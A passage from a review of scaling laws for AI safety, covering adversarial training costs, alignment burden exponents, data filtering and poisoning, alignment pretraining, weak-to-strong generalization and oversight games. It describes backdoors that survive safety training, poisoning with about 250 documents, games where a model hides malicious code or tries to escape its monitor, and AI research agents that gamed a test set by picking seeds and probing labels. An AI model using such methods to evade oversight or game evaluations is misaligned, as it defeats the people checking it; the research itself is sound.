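where A is the attack compute, D is the defence compute, and s is the slope. If s is 1, an attacker has to double spending whenever the defender does. At every size they studied, s was below 1. With an invented value of 0.5, a defender who spends four times as much forces the attacker to spend only twice as much.

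Larger models had higher curves, which corresponds to a larger k. If that trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. The defender would have to gain this advantage mainly by making the model larger, because with a slope below 1, further adversarial training at any one size increases the defender's compute by a larger proportion than the attacker's.

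The graph also compares the compute for training, which the defender does once per model, with the compute for attacks, which in these experiments required a new search for each input. An attack that uses much less compute than the defence could still take a lot of compute to repeat a million times, but someone seeking dangerous instructions may need only one success.

### A threshold that depends on the budget

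Canale's law for the alignment burden, B(N) = aN^α, covers only the defender's side. Its threshold of α = 1 applies only if the safety budget is proportional to N. If the budget instead grows as N^β, the burden's share of the budget scales as N^(α − β), so the threshold becomes α = β.

The Pythia models were all trained on about 300 billion tokens, so their pretraining compute is proportional to their size, N, and a safety budget set at a fixed share of that compute has a threshold of 1. In a family trained by Hoffmann's rule, tokens grow in proportion to parameters, so pretraining compute grows as N² and the same fixed share would have a threshold of 2. If a company's safety budget doesn't grow, the threshold is 0, and even a burden that grows as the square root of N will eventually exceed the budget.

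Canale's framework assumes that the burdens of separate risks add up, so the risk with the largest exponent eventually dominates the total. Suppose one risk takes 9% of a budget proportional to N and has an exponent of 0.5, while another takes 1% and has an exponent of 1.2. When N has grown a hundredfold, the two together take 3.4% of the budget, down from 10%. When N has grown a millionfold, they take about 16%, nearly all of it from the second risk. Canale also proves that with such a mixture, a law fitted on small models underestimates the burden on large ones. However, the burdens may not simply add up, since one round of training may correct several faults at once.

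### Howe's data as a measurement of burden

Howe and colleagues published the compute spent and the attack success rate throughout their Pythia training runs. Canale used these data for a first estimate of α, and publicly registered the analysis plan before looking at any outcomes. This guards against choosing a target or formula because it gives the nicest exponent. The result was still partly predictable, because the published paper had already reported that larger models needed fewer examples.

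The burden was the total compute used for adversarial training, including the search for attacks, until the attack success rate was 10% or lower on two tests in a row. The model's accuracy on ordinary inputs had to stay within 2 percentage points of its starting value. The spam task used eight model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two runs at each size. All 16 runs reached the target.

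The estimated exponent was 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. Over the whole range, model size grew about 340-fold and the compute needed for the correction grew about 33-fold. The correction's share of pretraining compute fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%.

The same runs can show both that scale helps and that larger models are less compute-efficient because the two analyses use different measures. Howe and colleagues compared absolute amounts of compute, which rise with model size. Canale compared those amounts with the pretraining budget, which rises faster. The number of examples needed falls as N^−0.42, so a model ten times as large needs about 38% as many.

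The exponent stayed below 1 when details of the analysis changed. A target of 5% gave 0.58 and one of 20% gave 0.47. Testing with weaker attacks gave 0.50, and leaving out any one size gave exponents between 0.55 and 0.66. When Canale left out the largest model and predicted its burden from the others, the measured burden fell within the prediction's 95% interval. Many loss laws are tested by extrapolation in this way, although this test covers only one step up in size.

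| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | scaling helps |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | scaling helps |
| Matching passwords | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | scaling helps |
| Comparing word lengths | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | undetermined |

The verdicts are based on wider intervals than those in the table, adjusted for multiple comparisons. Canale counts scaling as helpful only if the whole of the wider interval lies below 0.9.

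A more serious problem is that the training procedure changed with model size. To spend similar amounts of compute on every model, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and the attacks grew stronger over those rounds. The small models therefore spent many rounds on weak attacks. This probably inflated the compute they seemed to need for correction, which would make the exponent too low. The four smallest models did share one procedure, and on those alone the exponent was 0.25, but the interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to support a conclusion.

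### Three visible faults in Qwen2.5

Canale then ran a second registered study that used the same training recipe at every size. It covered seven Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and three faults that a developer might want to remove from an assistant. The models answered two-option questions, and the score came from the probabilities they assigned to the two answer letters.

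For truthfulness, the fault was choosing the false answer to TruthfulQA questions. For stated dispositions, it was choosing an answer that favoured things like gaining power or avoiding correction. For sycophancy, it was choosing the answer that agreed with an opinion the user had just expressed. To correct sycophancy, Canale trained each model to give the answer it had given when the user's opinion was left out.

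The training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, known as an adapter. The burden was the number of training examples needed to meet the target at two consecutive tests, while the MMLU score stayed within 2 points of its starting value. Multiplying the number of examples by model size converts the burden to compute and adds 1 to the exponent.

| Fault | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | Target | Exponent in compute | Interval used for the verdict | Verdict |
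|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 53% to 12% | 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | scaling helps |
| Risky dispositions | 37% to 48%, no clear trend | 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 61% to 96% | 55% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | undetermined |

The largest model is 144 times the size of the smallest. According to the fitted laws, it needs about 83 times as much compute as the smallest to correct sycophancy, about 11 times as much to correct risky dispositions, and slightly less than the smallest to correct false answers.

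A fault can become more common as models grow without becoming harder to correct. Sycophancy rose steeply with size, yet correcting it took no more examples in a model with 32 billion parameters than in one with 7 billion. Measuring only how often models misbehave before safety training therefore can't show whether alignment is getting harder in Canale's sense.

These measurements can depend heavily on the random seed. The original plan allowed only one sycophancy run at 72 billion parameters, and that run needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples. After seeing this result, Canale added two more runs that differed only in their random seed, and both met the target after 128 to 256 examples, about a sixteenth as many. With all three runs included, the exponent falls from 0.89 to 0.83 and remains undetermined. The disposition and truthfulness results at 72 billion parameters still come from one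 run each.

### The ends of the range

The favourable exponents depend heavily on what happened to the smallest and largest models.

The 0.5-billion-parameter model lost general ability during correction training. Only one of its six truthfulness and disposition runs met the target without losing more than 2 points on MMLU. None of the larger models lost ability in this way. This resembles Bai's finding that small models incur an alignment tax, though the training method differs and the crossover occurs at a much smaller model size. The loss of ability also makes the smallest model appear to need a lot of training, which lowers the fitted exponent.

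Leaving out the small models raises the exponent. For dispositions, it is 0.48 over the full range but 0.71 from 3 billion parameters up. For truthfulness, it is −0.05 over the full range, 0.18 from 3 billion up, and 0.63 from 7 billion up, where the interval runs from 0.07 to 1.19. When Canale fitted curves that allow the slope to change with size, the slope at 72 billion parameters was 1.15 for truthfulness and 0.99 for dispositions. Both estimates are very uncertain, and Canale hadn't planned these fits. Still, they mean the burden may be growing about as fast as model size at 72 billion parameters, and the slope there matters more to a developer planning a larger model than the average over the whole range.

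At the large end, the truthfulness target was almost met before training began. The largest model gave false answers 12% of the time and had to reach 10%, while the smallest had to come down from 53%. Canale checked how much this mattered by asking each model to halve its own starting rate instead. The exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57, and the verdict became undetermined. (The 0.09 is the original target measured by the slightly looser rule that this check required.)

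Whether that undermines the original result depends on what the developer wants to know. If the aim is a model that gives false answers at most 10% of the time, starting with a lower rate does reduce the corrective training needed. But the result is weak evidence that larger models learn more from each corrective example, because many of them had much less to learn.

### A second family of models

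Canale repeated the truthfulness and disposition experiments on five Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, keeping the code and decision rule unchanged. The exponents were −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for dispositions. Under the registered rule, scaling again helped in both cases.

The truthfulness result held up better under the checks than it had on Qwen2.5. It held without the smallest model and when the target was to halve each model's starting rate, but the disposition result did not hold up. Without the smallest model, which never reached the target, the disposition exponent was 0.85, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.20. The other four models needed almost the same number of examples at every size, which implies an exponent close to 1 in compute.

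Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer, so the replication doesn't show whether other companies' models behave the same way. The replication also used the same two-option questions, and training on these may partly teach a model how to answer this kind of test. Training on truthfulness lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 points on average, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. This could reflect real transfer between the two faults or a habit learned from the question format. Canale didn't test free-form answers.

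The burden also counts only training compute. It excludes testing, which took 45% to 71% of the GPU time for models with at least 3 billion parameters, and the work of finding faults, since the study started from faults that other researchers had already found. For a developer, finding an unknown fault may well be the harder part. If that work grows faster with model size than training does, a small exponent for training alone will understate how fast the total work grows.

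### A planted behaviour

Canale's fourth experiment concerned a fault that the developer might not know about. Following Hubinger's design, Canale planted a backdoor in five Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters that made them respond abusively whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Safety training then paired harmless requests with normal answers. Half the requests contained the trigger in one version, and none did in the other, as would happen if the developer didn't know the trigger.

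When the training examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 of them removed the backdoor at every model size. The number of examples needed was therefore roughly constant, and the compute needed grew with model size with an exponent of about 1, though the interval around that exponent is too wide to support a conclusion. When the examples did not include the trigger, 4,096 of them removed the backdoor from only one of the five models, the one with 3 billion parameters. In the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, most prompts containing the trigger still activated the backdoor at the end of training.

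The experiment supports Hubinger's finding that backdoors can survive safety training, but not the claim that larger models keep them better. The two smallest models also kept the backdoor, and Canale did only one run per model size. Canale also stored the backdoor in a separate adapter that safety training couldn't change, so the training could only counteract it. This may have made the backdoor more persistent than it would be in a model whose parameters can all change.

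Most of the runs without the trigger never reached the target, so the data are not enough to estimate an exponent for that version. They only show that reaching the target takes more than 4,096 examples. A developer who didn't know the trigger would be worse off, because they would see no sign that the target was still unmet.

For this reason, Canale's framework separates the alignment that ordinary tests show, the alignment that an additional audit shows, and the true alignment. Suppose a developer has corrected 90 faults and 30 remain hidden. Ordinary tests show that 100% of known faults are corrected. An audit that finds 80% of the hidden faults lowers the figure to 79%, and the true value is 75%. If the audit raises no false alarms, its figure can overstate the model's safety but not understate it. The size of the overstatement depends on the audit's detection rate, which the developer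 usually doesn't know.

### When preference training gets worse with size

In both Howe's and Canale's experiments, larger models usually needed fewer examples. But Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, report a case where the same safety training worked worse on larger models. They started with Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters whose safeguards had been removed by other people. They used DPO to train these models to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones, then tested them on harmful requests unlike those in the training data.

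With standard DPO, the share of harmful responses rose from under 10% in the smallest model to about 33% in the largest. The team's alternative kept it between 2% and 8% at all three sizes. It ranks the training pairs by how close the untrained model's own answer is to the safe one, and introduces the easy pairs first. It also splits training into three stages. At the end of each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model, and DPO penalizes moving too far from it.

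The methods therefore differ in how they handle the reference model as well as in the order of the data. The team tested these two changes separately in its main experiments, which used models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and three seeds. On Qwen3-8B, standard DPO left an average harmful response rate of about 38%. Gradually adding harder pairs, without changing the reference model, lowered the rate to 19%. Changing the reference model between stages, with random order inside each stage, lowered it only to 34%. Both changes together gave 13%. Ordering therefore seems to account for most of the gain on this model, though the team didn't repeat the comparison at other sizes.

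Those three-seed results also weaken the claim that the new method is equally safe at every size. In the comparison across sizes, which used one seed, Qwen3-8B had a harmful response rate of about 4% after training with the new method. Its three-seed average was 13%, well outside the range of 2% to 8%. The main experiments used slightly less training data, which may explain the higher rate, because the amount of data had a large effect on this model. In single runs, the rate was 4% with all the training pairs, 16% with three quarters of them and 46% with half. With half the data, the new method did worse than standard DPO did with all of it.

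It isn't clear that size caused the decline under standard DPO either. The 8-billion-parameter model came from a different maker than the two smaller ones, and may have had its safeguards removed more thoroughly. The team also used the same learning rate and penalty at every size. Rafailov and colleagues found that, with the same DPO penalties, large models move less from their starting point than small ones. If that happened here, the largest model may in effect have been trained too little, and a higher learning rate or a weaker penalty might have removed the trend.

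In the main experiments, the new method improved safety but lowered MMLU scores by 0.9 to 3.0 points compared with standard DPO. This drop is an alignment tax, but the two methods reached different levels of safety, so it doesn't show which would lower MMLU scores more at the same level of safety.

### Does an exponent belong to the risk or the method?

Changing the training method can completely change the result for the same risk. In Howe's data, adversarial training with attacks found by a search reduced the success rate of that kind of attack to 10% at every model size on the spam task. Training with random strings never reached 10% on any task or at any size, and its lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%. The burden has an exponent of 0.60 under the first method and no measured value under the second. The backdoor result also depended on the method, since training took either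 a few hundred examples or more than 4,096 depending only on whether it included the trigger.

Differences between risks are harder to establish. With one recipe, Canale found exponents of −0.05 for truthfulness, 0.48 for dispositions and 0.89 for sycophancy. These suggest a separate law for each risk, but the differences may partly reflect targets that weren't equally demanding. When each model instead had to remove half of its own fault, and the results were read by a looser rule, the exponents were 0.57, 0.44 and 0.70. (For sycophancy, removing half meant going halfway from the starting rate to 50%, the rate expected by chance.) Under the same rule, the original targets gave 0.09, 0.48 and 0.72. The gap between the highest and lowest exponent therefore shrank from 0.63 to 0.26, and the intervals are wide enough that the remaining differences could easily be noise.

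Canale treats an exponent as a property of the risk, the method and the evaluation together. The data support this better than the idea that sycophancy or deception has its own fixed exponent. Laws for loss also depend on the training recipe, as the disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann showed. A developer can still use such a law by measuring the burden on small models with the exact method and target planned for the large one. If the method later changes, the developer has to measure again, because a better method may lower a, α or both. Over a hundredfold increase in size, reducing α by 0.15 lowers the burden as much as halving a. That 0.15 is smaller than the uncertainty in even the best-measured exponent on the spam task.

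## Data experiments: what filtering and poisoning do at larger scale

Safety training changes what a model does with knowledge it already has. A developer can also filter a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data, so that the model learns as little of it as possible. An attacker can poison the data by adding harmful documents. The effects of filtering and poisoning could each grow or shrink as models and datasets get larger.

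### Filtering measured as lost compute

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether filtering keeps working as models grow. They couldn't train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They tried to minimize a model's knowledge of medicine while preserving its knowledge of related subjects such as biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, using more data for larger models in line with Hoffmann's rule.

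They compared two kinds of filter. Document filtering drops every page that a classifier marks as medical. Token filtering takes out only medical words and phrases. Its strictest form, token removal, replaces each medical token with a placeholder that the model is never trained to predict. Token filtering is more precise because medicine is scattered across the web. Only about 23% of pages contained no medical tokens, and about half the tokens in the pages the document classifier flagged weren't medical.

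Rathi and Radford measure a filter's strength as a compute slowdown. They plot unfiltered models' loss on medical text against compute, on logarithmic axes. For a filtered model trained with compute C, they use the plot to find the compute C_b at which an unfiltered model reaches the same medical loss. The slowdown is C / C_b.

Suppose an unfiltered model has a loss of 3.0 on medical text, and this loss falls as compute increases, with an exponent of 0.05. A filtered model trained with the same compute has a loss of 4.0. The slowdown is (4.0 / 3.0)^(1/0.05), or about 315, so an unfiltered model could reach a loss of 4.0 with 1/315 of the compute. A filtered loss of 3.3 would give a slowdown of only about 7. The slowdown is also sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of 0.06, a filtered loss of 4.0 would give a slowdown of about 120.

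In the real experiment, the slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filter. The paper plots the slowdown for every size but gives numbers only for the largest model, where it was over 7,000-fold for token removal and around 30-fold for document filtering. With the invented exponent of 0.05, those slowdowns would correspond to losses 56% and 19% above the unfiltered model's.

The 7,000 figure is probably less certain than the document-filtering figure. A model trained by Hoffmann's rule with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would have about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the main series has 61 million, so the figure seems to depend on extrapolating the unfiltered models' trend below that size.

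### Why a smaller exponent helps the filter

The filtered models' medical loss fell with a smaller exponent than the unfiltered models' did. If α is the unfiltered exponent and α_f the filtered one, then

slowdown ∝ C^(1 − α_f/α)

The slowdown would be the same at every scale if the exponents were equal. With hypothetical exponents of 0.05 and 0.03, it grows as C^0.4, so each tenfold increase in compute makes it about 2.5 times larger.

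Larger filtered models still know more medicine than smaller ones, even as the slowdown grows. In the same example, C_b grows as C^0.6, so when a filtered model's compute rises 1,000-fold, the compute an unfiltered model needs to match its medical knowledge rises about 63-fold. If knowledge of a subject becomes dangerous above some fixed level, C_b matters more than the slowdown.

The filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored near chance on two medical exams. The subjects meant to be kept suffered little. Token filtering slightly lowered the models' biology scores and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering harmed biology less than document filtering did at the same medical loss. More aggressive filtering raised the loss on everything.

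Filtering also didn't prevent later safety training. When Rathi and Radford trained the largest models to refuse medical questions, the model with token removal refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing ordinary requests notably more often. But the model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

An attacker who has a model's parameters can fine-tune it on medical text until it matches an unfiltered model. This took a smaller share of pretraining compute in larger models, whatever the safeguard. But as models grew, filtering became harder to undo relative to unlearning, which tries to erase a subject from a finished model. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a leading unlearning method.

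### Filtering for quality

Most filtering is instead meant to remove spam, repetition and other text that developers consider useless. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that such filtering matters less as compute grows and does harm with enough compute.

One experiment compared 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. Models of several sizes were trained on each dataset, with the data repeated as often as was useful. At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered text looked unlikely ever to catch up with those trained on most of the filtered versions. At 330 million or more, models trained on the unfiltered text eventually beat those trained on any of the five.

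Mohri and colleagues found that even badly damaged text could help. They shuffled the words within additional web pages and added these pages to the training data. A model with 330 million parameters became better at predicting normal text, except with the largest amount of shuffled text, where training stopped before the model caught up. Shuffled pages still show which words belong together, such as "France" and "Paris". The researchers expect false statements to be more harmful, but in a small check of Common Crawl, pages supporting the right answer to an exam question outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one.

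With larger datasets, models had to train longer before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. A model with one billion parameters needed about one pass through a dataset of 670 million tokens, three passes for 2 billion tokens and ten for 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. From these crossover points, the team predicted that training on an unfiltered 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl would outperform training on text filtered with RefinedWeb, a standard filter, at about 10^30 operations. That is roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far.

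Two versions of the calculation gave similar answers, but both use the same crossing points, and the team extrapolated some of those from unfinished runs. The prediction also involves a dataset 24,000 times larger than any in the experiments. The evidence supports the direction of the effect much more strongly than the date at which a developer could drop quality filters.

These results are compatible with Rathi and Radford's because the two teams have different goals. Both found that removing text deprives a large model of whatever it could have learned from that text. Mohri and colleagues count this as damage because they want the lowest loss on general text, whereas Rathi and Radford filter text precisely to keep the loss high on one subject. A developer could sensibly stop filtering for quality and continue filtering out instructions for making weapons.

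But if large models can learn from shuffled pages, they may also learn from the fragments that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could follow a U-shaped trend, in which very large models pick up a dangerous ability from a few leaked examples or from pages they find with a search tool. They saw no such reversal in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Research on poisoning gives some idea of how few examples might be enough.

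### A constant count or a constant share

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on data containing a small fraction of harmful examples. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour from less exposure. In the paper's 2024 preprint, this trend was statistically significant after five passes through the data on two datasets, one about answering harmful questions and one about planting a bias. However, larger versions of Google's Gemma 2 models were probably less susceptible than smaller ones.

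An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples made a 3-billion-parameter model misclassify text more than twice as often as a 770-million-parameter model.

In pretraining, larger models also see more clean data, which might dilute the poison. If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, the attacker has to plant ten times as many documents when the dataset grows tenfold. If it needs a fixed number of documents, the same number is enough at any scale, even as their share of the data shrinks towards zero.

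Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested a simple backdoor attack that made models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. If the attack had needed the same share of the data at every size, the largest model would have required about 5,400 poisoned documents.

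"Near-constant" is a rough measurement, though, because the number of poisoned examples needed lies somewhere between 100 and 250 at each model size. It could rise or fall by a factor of 2.5 over the whole range of sizes without changing these results, so a power law in model size could have any exponent from about −0.3 to 0.3. The training curves narrow this somewhat, because models of all sizes learned the backdoors at similar stages of training. The result is still compatible with Bowen's trend, since larger models could learn from fewer examples while the extra clean data slightly weakened the attack.

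Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, using 1,000 to 100,000 examples in total. The attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to reach 80% success, whatever the total. The learning rate mattered more than the total number of examples. Raising it 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

The team fitted a formula in which the number of poisoned examples grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, and so barely increases. With the published constants, the formula gives 32 examples for the smallest dataset and 37 for the largest, well below the measured range. Rounding may explain this, because the formula is very sensitive to a constant printed as 0.9. The team also warns that many other formulas would fit about as well.

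If a model needs the same number of documents to learn a harmful behavior at any scale, a filter can fail as datasets grow. Suppose one document in ten million teaches the behavior and gets past the filter. A dataset of one billion documents then contains 100 of these, and a dataset of ten billion contains 1,000. If the model needs 250 to learn the behavior, the filter works at the smaller scale and fails at the larger one, although its error rate hasn't changed.

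This probably applies better to narrow behaviours than to whole subjects. A backdoor links a single trigger to a response, whereas medicine is a large body of facts, which may explain why the medical filter's effect kept getting stronger. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours may need more data. They also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training, and further training on clean data weakened some of the backdoors they planted.

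### Training on text about AI

Pretraining data can also influence how a model behaves as an assistant. Much of what people write about AI describes systems that deceive or seek power, and a model might learn to expect this of an AI and act accordingly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each.

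One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, the team added synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices, which made up about 1% of the data. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios, only some of which resembled those in the synthetic documents.

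| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The benefit extended to scenarios that the documents didn't cover, but the harm from bad examples did not. Filtering seems better suited to keeping a model ignorant of a subject than to teaching it how to act, since a model that has never read about an AI facing a particular choice has little to imitate.

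Much of the benefit remained after fine-tuning and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained with bad examples also ended up better than the unfiltered one, so pretraining scores alone don't predict the final ranking. Adding good examples lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points, but some of that drop could be chance because each condition was run only once.

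Tice and colleagues trained models of only one size, so there is no scaling law for alignment pretraining yet. They leave that to future work and ask whether a fixed number of documents would be enough for larger models. If the documents instead had to stay at 1% of the training data, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 150 billion tokens of synthetic text, about 27 times as much as they used.

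Differences in timing make it harder to tell whether the number of good examples matters or their share of the training data. When the team added only 500 million tokens of good examples, in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining, the final model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time. When they spread about ten times as many tokens over the whole of pretraining, it did so 13.2% of the time. To separate count from share, researchers would have to train models of several sizes with the same timing, once with a fixed number of added tokens and once with a fixed percentage. This would take a lot of compute, since each of the team's runs at 6.9 billion parameters took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

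## Oversight experiments: weaker overseers and stronger models

RLHF, safety training and data filtering all rely on a person or another model to tell good outputs from bad ones. This gets harder when the model being trained is better at the task than its overseer. The capability gap is the difference in general ability between an overseer and the model it oversees. A scaling law for oversight would describe how much supervision worsens as this gap widens.

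### Strong students with weak teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small language model in place of the human overseer. They fine-tuned it on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, mistakes included, and a second copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

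The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher scores 60% on a test, the student scores 75%, and the copy trained on correct labels scores 90%, which is the ceiling. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so the PGR is 50%.

Even when PGR stays constant, a larger student can fall further short of its ceiling. If a larger student with the same teacher has a ceiling of 98% and also recovers half of the gap, it scores 79%, which is 19 points below its ceiling, compared with 15 for the smaller student.

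Students almost always beat their teachers, but the trend depended on the task:

| Task | Gap recovered with plain fine-tuning | Trend as the student grows and the teacher stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks (median) | over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | rises |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the weakest teachers, sometimes over 40% when the gap is small | falls |
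| Comparisons of ChatGPT answers | about 10%, almost never over 20% | stays low |

The result for comparisons of ChatGPT answers matters most for alignment, because RLHF trains its reward models on comparisons like these. Burns and colleagues conclude that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to models much more capable than people.

Larger students copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, although the training rewarded copying. The team suggests that the errors of smaller models are hard for pretrained models to fit. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the labels once, much as in overoptimisation. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on the ChatGPT comparisons and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that peak requires the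 correct labels, which the overseer is assumed not to have.

The trend also depends on the method. On the language tasks, one method added a term to the training loss that reinforces the student's confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made small students slightly worse. On chess, training in stages helped, with each model teaching a slightly larger one. Staged training helped little on the language tasks and not at all on the ChatGPT comparisons.

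Burns and colleagues did not fit a scaling law to these results, and they list as an open question whether the results can be extrapolated across many orders of magnitude. They also give two reasons why the results may be too optimistic. First, future models will have learned from human text to predict what people say, so they may copy human errors more easily than these students copied a small model's errors. Second, the students' pretraining data probably included similar tasks written up by people who could do them, but no human text will contain knowledge that only a superhuman model has.

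### Closing the gap on small models

Follow-up work also finds that the teacher's quality matters, but hasn't produced a scaling law either. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error. The main limits come from the weak model and the training objective. The theory also implies that training too long on weak labels can hurt the student, which is consistent with the overfitting Burns saw.

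*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when the teacher and student are closer in size. A 7-billion-parameter student gained more from a teacher of its own size than from one with 1.5 billion parameters. The paper also concludes that larger students gain more, because a 7-billion-parameter student with a 3-billion-parameter teacher improved more than a 3-billion-parameter student with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. But the larger student also had a teacher twice as large, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the student's size from that of the teacher's.

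*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a much higher PGR, using a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods to predict which of two chat answers people preferred, and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine AI agents working in parallel reached 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

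The 97% is probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see their test-set score each time. Some used this to pick random seeds that happened to score well, and some worked out correct labels by changing one answer and checking the score. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while a second method worked on mathematics but failed on code.

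Scale was a bigger problem. One of the leading methods had a PGR of 78% on the small models. When the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the model improved by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that asking the larger model for a single letter was too crude a way to elicit its own judgements. They also warn that ideas discovered on small models may fail on large ones. A PGR from one pair of models, however high, doesn't show how PGR changes with scale.

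### Ratings for overseer and overseen

Burns's teachers made honest mistakes, and nothing in the experiment was trying to get past them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied overseers with an opponent. They treated oversight as a game that either side can win and rated the players with Elo ratings, the system used in chess:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

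Here p is the overseer's chance of winning, G is the overseer's rating and H is the rating of the model it oversees. Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a 400-point deficit gives it a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%.

Every model received two ratings in each game, one as overseer and one as the overseen model. The team compared these with the model's general ability, g, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two chatbots. They expected a curve with two plateaus. Below some ability g₁, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements don't help. Above some ability g₂, it already plays as well as possible. In between, the game rating E rises in a straight line:

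E(g) = E₁ + α × (g − g₁)

E₁ is the height of the lower plateau and α is the slope. With a slope of 0.5, a model that gains 100 points of general ability gains 50 points in the game. All three parts of the curve appeared in a simple counting game with a known best strategy. For the more realistic games, the team used a statistical criterion to decide whether the data justified the plateaus.

In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge who can't see the source text chooses between two models arguing for opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates.

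| Game | Overseer's rating as ability grows | Overseen model's rating as ability grows | Estimated success of oversight at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | rises faster | rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | rises | flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | nearly flat | rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | rises | mostly flat | 9.4% |

The slopes favour the overseer in three of the four games, which means that overseers gain ground as both sides improve. They may still start far behind. In Wargames, for example, the slopes favour the overseer, but the success rate is the lowest of the four.

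Debate also looks better in the table than it is, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. However, the 51.7% is the estimated chance that a whole chain of oversight steps succeeds, so the chance of success in a single debate may be higher. For example, two debates in a row, each with a 72% chance of success, would both succeed about 52% of the time.

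The debaters' flat line is more encouraging. Persuasiveness helps the side with the right answer as much as the side with the wrong one, so making both debaters stronger needn't mislead the judge. Engels and colleagues found this pattern on three of four datasets, while on BoolQ's yes/no questions stronger judges did hardly any better either. They cite earlier studies by Kenton's and Khan's teams in which stronger debaters sometimes made judges more accurate. However, each dataset supplied only 20 questions, and the setup assumes that the debaters oppose each other, whereas advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

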